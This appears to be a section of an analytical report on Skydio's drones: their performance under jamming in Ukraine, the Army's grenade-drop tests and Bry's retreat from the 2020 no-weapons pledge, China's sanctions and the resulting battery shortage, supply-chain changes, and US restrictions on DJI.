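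Skydio changed both navigation and radio for the X10. Elbuz's *American drones are failing in the war in Ukraine*, a summary of the Journal's report, describes a drone that switches frequencies automatically when jammed and can fly high without GPS. Switching works well against a jammer that covers a narrow band. An enemy can respond by covering more frequencies, but a jammer that spreads the same power over ten times the bandwidth has a tenth as much on each frequency. The enemy can make up the difference with more or stronger jammers. In October 2026 Skydio was still working on the radio link, pairing its drones with jam-resistant radios from the defence company L3Harris, as CPM Defence Network's *Skydio zeigt vernetzte Fähigkeiten auf dem Gefechtsfeld* (2026) reported.

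The best evidence that the changes worked is Skydio's own claim, reported by the Kyiv Post in November 2024, that the X10 was the first American drone to pass Ukraine's electronic-warfare tests and that Kyiv had then ordered thousands. The article quotes no Ukrainian official on the tests. Elbuz's summary says only that Ukraine had "requested" thousands, and neither account gives a number delivered. Skydio was also rationing batteries by then because of China's sanctions, so the number requested should not be taken as the number in use.

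Skydio took the criticism seriously. Bry told Axios in August 2024 that he had visited Ukraine twice that year and was hiring a team there, and he later said that "hard lessons in Ukraine" had improved the X10D. The Army's large order suggests that American soldiers like the drone. But most of them have flown it in training, which doesn't show how long it would last against Russian jamming. Independent accounts of the X10 at the front in 2025 and 2026 are scarce.

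Useful evidence would include how often X10s complete their missions under jamming and how many flights each one survives. The number of flights matters because it determines the cost of each one. If a drone has a fixed chance $p$ of being lost on each flight, it lasts $1/p$ flights on average, so each flight costs the drone's price times $p$. A $20,000 drone lost once in 50 flights costs $400 a flight, and so does a $2,000 drone lost once in five. An X10D can be worth buying in a war where cheap Chinese drones are common, but only if it survives many more flights or detects things they miss.

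Skydio's drones have also been used, with less controversy, to document suspected war crimes. The company's software combines overlapping photographs taken from many angles into a 3D model of a damaged building. Investigators can still measure the model after crews have cleared the rubble. This work suits the technology better than scouting does, because much of it can be done away from the heaviest jamming and a delay in getting the pictures hardly matters.

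### Grenades and the 2020 principles

In July 2020, the month it unveiled the X2, Skydio published a set of principles for responsible use. It wrote, "We will not put weapons on our drones", promised to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons, and ruled out sales to repressive regimes. Read literally, the first promise covers only weapons that Skydio attaches itself, but Bry told The Verge at the time that Skydio also wouldn't work with a company that planned to arm its drones.

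Army soldiers at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany armed an X10D anyway, using a 3D-printed release mechanism to drop live M67 hand grenades, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). DroneXL first reported the tests in June 2025. Some people thought Skydio should shut such experiments down, but Bry disagreed. He explained why in a June 2026 interview with The Verge, *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*, where he said he had "gotten some things wrong" and that Skydio's earlier statements had led people to believe it would prevent the military from arming its drones.

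Bry thinks it is "dangerously misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to overrule soldiers, who risk their lives and answer to elected leaders. He also argues that bans produce "adverse selection", because the American military has lawyers and would probably obey Skydio's terms, perhaps by not buying the drone at all. Terrorists and hostile states would ignore the terms, so a ban would restrict only the buyers Skydio trusts most.

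Bry's second argument holds for terrorists, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. A company's ban governs what its engineers build as well as what its customers do, a distinction Nilay Patel pressed him on in an interview for The Verge. Skydio can't stop a soldier from 3D-printing a grenade dropper, but it can decline to design a better one or write software to aim it. A contract could also restrain the many Skydio customers that are neither the Pentagon nor its enemies, such as police departments.

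Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, led six companies in a pledge not to weaponise their robots, and its terms of sale forbid customers from using its robots as weapons. It argues that arming robots that can move around where people live risks serious harm and damages public trust in all such machines. The same concern applies to Skydio, because its X10 flies over American cities and the military version, the X10D, is used in war. People who have seen the X10D drop grenades may find it harder to accept even an unarmed police drone overhead.

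The EFF fears that police drones will eventually carry weapons too. It read Bry's comments as a signal that Skydio won't restrict how customers use its products. That reading is a stretch, because Bry was talking about the military. But the EFF is right that where no law forbids armed police drones, the public relies on the goodwill of the companies that sell them. Axon, Skydio's distributor to police, once paused work on a Taser-armed drone for schools after a public backlash. The EFF wants laws that bar police drones and robots from inflicting any bodily harm, including with pepper spray or rubber bullets.

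Bry and the EFF both want elected officials to decide. Skydio likewise wrote in its 2020 announcement that private industry "should not be the final arbiter of appropriate conduct". They disagree about what a company should do before the law addresses the issue. Bry would leave the choice to the customer, which is easier to defend for an army with its own rules on the use of force than for a police department in a city that has never debated the question. DroneXL called his position both defensible and self-serving, which is fair because it removes a limit on what Skydio can sell.

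Bry did not withdraw the promise to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. A person released the grenades in the Army's tests, and Bry told Axios in 2024 that human judgment would remain essential to "ethical conflict". But if his objection to bright lines is valid for grenade droppers, it seems to apply to autonomous weapons too, and he hasn't explained why the second promise should still hold when the first does not.

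The "hunter" role makes that promise harder to interpret. If an X10D found a vehicle and passed its position to an attack drone that struck without anyone approving the target, Skydio's drone would be unarmed but still part of a fully autonomous lethal system. The 2020 principles, which were still on Skydio's website in November 2026, don't address that case.

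## China's sanctions and the supply chain

China's government counts Skydio as an American military company. On 10 October 2024 its foreign ministry sanctioned Skydio, the warship builder Huntington Ingalls Industries and the drone maker Edge Autonomy, along with ten executives from these and other firms. The ten included Skydio's Adam Bry and its Asia-Pacific general manager, Tom Moss.

In its *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military Companies and Senior Executives* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it was responding to the United States' announcement of "substantial military assistance" to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The package was worth $567 million, according to AFP's *US drone maker says China sanctions to hit supply chain* (2024). Under its Law on Countering Foreign Sanctions, China froze any property the three companies had in the country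 and barred all organisations and people there from dealing with them. The executives faced the same measures and were also banned from entering China, including Hong Kong and Macao.

In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, a note to customers that month, Bry wrote that Skydio's only customer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency. The ministry did not mention the agency's drones or explain what part, if any, Skydio had in the American aid.

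### One battery per drone

Skydio built its drones in the United States, but it bought all its batteries from Dongguan Poweramp, a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group TDK. DroneXL (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese authorities directly ordered Poweramp to cut ties with Skydio. Poweramp's Japanese ownership didn't protect the supply, because the sanctions applied to every organisation in China.

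Bry told customers that Skydio had a substantial stock of batteries but didn't expect new suppliers until spring 2025. Until then it would ship one battery with each drone. If customers received less than a full set, Skydio would extend their software licences, warranties and support by however long the missing batteries took to arrive. Chang and Wu report in *US drone maker Skydio faces battery crisis amid China sanctions* that the company also sought help from Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, and from Taiwan's leaders.

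An X10 flies for at most about 40 minutes, and closer to 30 in practice. A crew with spare batteries can land, swap and take off again, while a crew with one has to wait for it to charge. If a flight lasts $F$ minutes, charging takes $C$ minutes and each of $n$ batteries has its own charger, the drone can spend this share of the time in the air:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{nF}{F+C}\right)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a flight lasts 30 minutes and charging takes an hour. A drone with one battery can fly a third of the time, and with three it can fly almost continuously. A search team with one battery and nowhere to charge it gets a single half-hour flight, including the trip out and back. Having only one battery matters much less for a drone in a dock, since it recharges there between flights anyway. The shortage would therefore have hurt soldiers, search teams and inspectors in the field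 most.

It also left crews without a spare if their battery failed. In January 2025 Skydio issued a safety update for a rare power problem, and drones with the new software would not fly on batteries that hadn't been updated. DroneXL (2025) reported that updating a battery took only 30 to 60 seconds. A damaged battery, however, would have grounded the drone until a replacement came.

Skydio couldn't simply order a similar battery elsewhere. A drone's battery pack contains cells, a circuit that monitors them and a case that locks into the airframe. New cells have to deliver enough current for take-off and gusts without adding much weight. Bachrach estimated in 2021 that a pack 40 grams heavier would shorten a flight by nearly two minutes on Skydio's earlier drones. The manufacturer then has to test the pack in heat, cold and vibration and through repeated charging. Lithium batteries must also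 pass separate safety tests before anyone can ship them. Cells are hard to find outside China, which controls more than 70% of the global battery market, according to Exiger's *China Restricts Supply of Components to Top U.S. Drone Maker* (2024), though Exiger sells software for finding supply-chain risks. Skydio had begun developing other suppliers before the sanctions but still expected to need about six more months.

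Rationing was still in force in late February 2025. That spring, the 101st Airborne received X10Ds within a month of the Army's urgent request, so Skydio could supply at least its priority customers by then. Normal supply probably returned in the spring or summer.

Despite the shortage, Skydio raised $170 million in November 2024, and the investment firm Linse Capital projected revenue of $180 million for that year, up from $100 million in 2023, according to Chang and Wu.

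### Why China chose Skydio

The best-documented motive is Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had sanctioned nine American companies under the same law in September 2024, after an arms sale to the island, and issued a similar order in December after another. The executives it named in October also fit this motive, since besides Moss they included Lockheed Martin's director for Asia and a Northrop Grumman director responsible for Indo-Pacific strategy. But many American companies do more for Taiwan's defence than sell drones to its fire service, so Taiwan alone doesn't explain why Skydio was one of only three companies on the list.

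Bry told The Verge in 2026 that China imposed the sanctions to protect DJI, in retaliation for American action against the Chinese company. A US official suspected the same in 2024, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*, which cites the Financial Times. The timing makes this plausible, because Congress was considering a ban on DJI and Bry had testified that June to a House committee on countering China's drone industry (Bry, 2024, *Statement of Adam Bry*). He has also had to deny that Skydio lobbied to ban DJI instead of competing with it, according to International Intrigue's *China hits leading US drone-maker with sanctions*. Still, the official offered only a suspicion, and Bry gains from portraying Skydio as the rival that Beijing fears. Protecting DJI also can't explain the sanctions on Huntington Ingalls, which builds warships.

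Mathieu Duchâtel, an analyst at the Montaigne Institute in Paris, argued that China wanted both to strengthen its own industry and to support Russia. Ukraine had asked for thousands of X10s, so a battery shortage could have helped Russia, but that possible effect is weak evidence of what Chinese officials intended. China says it is neutral in the war.

These motives are compatible. Taiwan explains why China issued sanctions that month, and rivalry with DJI is a reasonable explanation for including Skydio. The case that Ukraine was a motive is much weaker. In June 2026, China restricted exports to Skydio's competitors Red Cat and Teal, but also to Oshkosh Defense, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). These later restrictions don't show whether Beijing was targeting American drone makers or military suppliers in general.

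### Later restrictions and the trade truce

China added two more restrictions on Skydio in 2025, this time through its commerce ministry. It then eased both as part of trade talks with the United States.

| Measure | What it forbids | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry sanctions, October 2024 | Any dealings with Skydio by people or organisations in China | The commerce ministry's later announcements did not cover them |
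| Export-control list, March 2025 | Chinese exports to Skydio of dual-use items, meaning goods with civilian and military uses | Lifted on 10 November 2025 |
| Unreliable entity list, April 2025 | Trade with China and new investment there | Suspended, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026 |

CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China was lifting the March export controls on all 15 companies affected. The April listing covered 11 companies, including Skydio and BRINC, another American drone maker, and China suspended it for 90 days in May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. China suspended it again that November, for a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported the latest extension, which runs to about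 10 January 2027.

The foreign ministry's order is separate from the April list and was made under a different law. While the order stands, a Chinese battery company would break the law by supplying Skydio, even if China permanently removed Skydio from the list. If China withdrew the order too, Skydio would still be unwise to depend on a Chinese supplier again, because Beijing has shown that it can quickly suspend or restore such restrictions to suit its negotiations.

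### Beyond the first tier of suppliers

Skydio says it has moved its direct suppliers out of China. Its head of national security strategy, Mark Valentine, discussed the change on a podcast in August 2025. *Mark Valentine on How Sanctions Made Skydio Supply Chain Independent* (Forisha, 2025) summarised it as "complete supply chain independence". Bry was more careful when The Verge asked him in June 2026 whether Skydio's drones contained Chinese parts, answering "very, very, very, very few" and saying that any company claiming to have none was deluding itself.

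Bry claims that Skydio no longer has any "first-level" dependencies on China. He uses the term for the companies that sell Skydio its camera modules, processors, circuit boards, metals and plastics, and for their suppliers as far as Skydio can trace them. Many components now come from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Bry can't be sure whether a small part on a circuit board or the material inside another component still comes from China.

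Skydio's battery and motor suppliers could themselves depend on Chinese parts or materials. A Korean company could sell Skydio a battery pack made with Chinese cells, or with non-Chinese cells that contain Chinese graphite. A motor made in Taiwan could contain Chinese magnets. China still requires export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnet materials containing them, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*. It also still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users, who could include buyers of the X10D.

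Moving first-tier suppliers out of China makes it harder for China to cut off Skydio's supplies. In 2024 China could stop Skydio's battery supply with an order to one factory in Dongguan. To do the same through a Korean or Taiwanese supplier, China would have to trace where its materials went or restrict sales to that supplier's other customers too. But a general shortage of magnets or battery materials would still affect Skydio along with other buyers.

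American certification gives buyers some assurance. In July 2026 Skydio (2026) announced that the X10, its dock and the R10 had joined the Pentagon's Blue UAS Cleared List. Government officials check the supply chains of the 67 drones on that list, while companies report their own compliance with the broader procurement rules, according to War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026). Even the official system had a loophole for motors until recently. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* points out that the rules don't cover many components. A separate ban on Pentagon purchases of batteries from CATL, a large Chinese manufacturer, takes effect only in October 2027.

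In April 2026 Skydio promised to invest $3.5 billion in the United States over five years, including more than $1 billion for domestic suppliers. It plans a factory five times the size of its present one, where some suppliers could make parts on site. *AI drone company Skydio announces $3.5 billion investment in US manufacturing* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that Skydio aims to bring production of motors, batteries and microchips to America, which implies that much of it is still abroad. The investment averages $700 million a year, while Skydio's annual revenue was in the hundreds of millions, so the plan depends on rapid growth. Other American battery projects are also at an early stage. *Global Ordnance and Sparkz target US drone battery production in 2027* (Singsit, 2026) described one for military drones that hasn't started production.

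### American restrictions on DJI

While Skydio was replacing its Chinese suppliers, the US government was restricting its own purchases from DJI, Skydio's main Chinese competitor. The Pentagon has put DJI on a list of companies that it says support China's military, and the Defense Department is barred from contracting with companies on the list, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026). Other laws limit federal agencies' purchases of Chinese drones.

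The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, went much further in December 2025 by adding foreign-made drones to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. Because drones need radios, companies can't sell a new model in the United States without FCC authorisation, and equipment on the list can't get it. People could still fly drones they already owned, and earlier authorisations stayed in force. Chula Vista's police were still flying DJI aircraft in May 2026. But cheap DJI drones became hard to find, and some buyers turned to grey-market imports from Canada.

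The FCC's rule also covers drones with foreign components, with a few exceptions, according to DRONELIFE (2026). Skydio uses parts from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, so its new models may need one of those exceptions.

DJI responded that the government had not published the evidence behind the decision and that the concerns about its data security reflected protectionism. Bry, who defends the restrictions, thinks a Chinese-made drone in a dock at a nuclear plant is a direct cybersecurity risk. He also argues that buying Chinese consumer drones strengthens an industry that also supplies military drones. This economic argument could justify excluding Chinese drones even if nobody ever found a security flaw in one, so DJI can't answer it by proving that its data are safe.

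In Sacra's *Director of UAS Operations at NV5 on navigating the DJI ban*, a director of drone operations at the engineering firm NV5 said that replacements from Skydio or its American competitor Freefly cost two or three times as much as DJI's drones and have worse sensors, zoom and flight time. The price gap is wider for volunteer fire departments that used consumer models. The Verge's Nilay Patel gave $800 as a typical price for those, about a nineteenth of what a basic X10 costs. Bry pointed to the $6,000 R10, but that is an indoor drone, poorly suited to searching a forest.

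Bry also argued that docked drones can cost less per mission once buyers count pilots' time and training. Whether they do depends on how often they fly. Patel quoted a price of $25,000 a year for a drone with cloud software, which Bry accepted for some configurations. At that price, a city that sends its drone to 500 calls a year pays $50 per call, while a volunteer team that uses its drone for ten searches a year pays $2,500 per search.

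The restrictions help Skydio by removing cheaper alternatives, but it's hard to tell how much of its growth they caused. Linse Capital's figures imply 80% growth in 2024, before the FCC acted. In an interview reported by JBizNews' *Skydio CEO Declares Full Commitment to U.S. Manufacturing Amid China Sanctions*, Bry said that by April 2026 Skydio's main constraint was how many drones it could make. It therefore couldn't immediately serve every customer DJI lost. Bry says Skydio beats DJI in direct trials of docked drones, but concedes that China has the advantage in hand-flown ones. Most of Skydio's business is in the United States, so its civilian sales in countries where DJI can compete freely would be a better test.

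DJI is still fighting the Pentagon's designation. In August 2026 a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case because the lower court had relied only on unclassified evidence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026). Winning would remove the designation, but the FCC's separate rule would keep DJI's new models off the American market.
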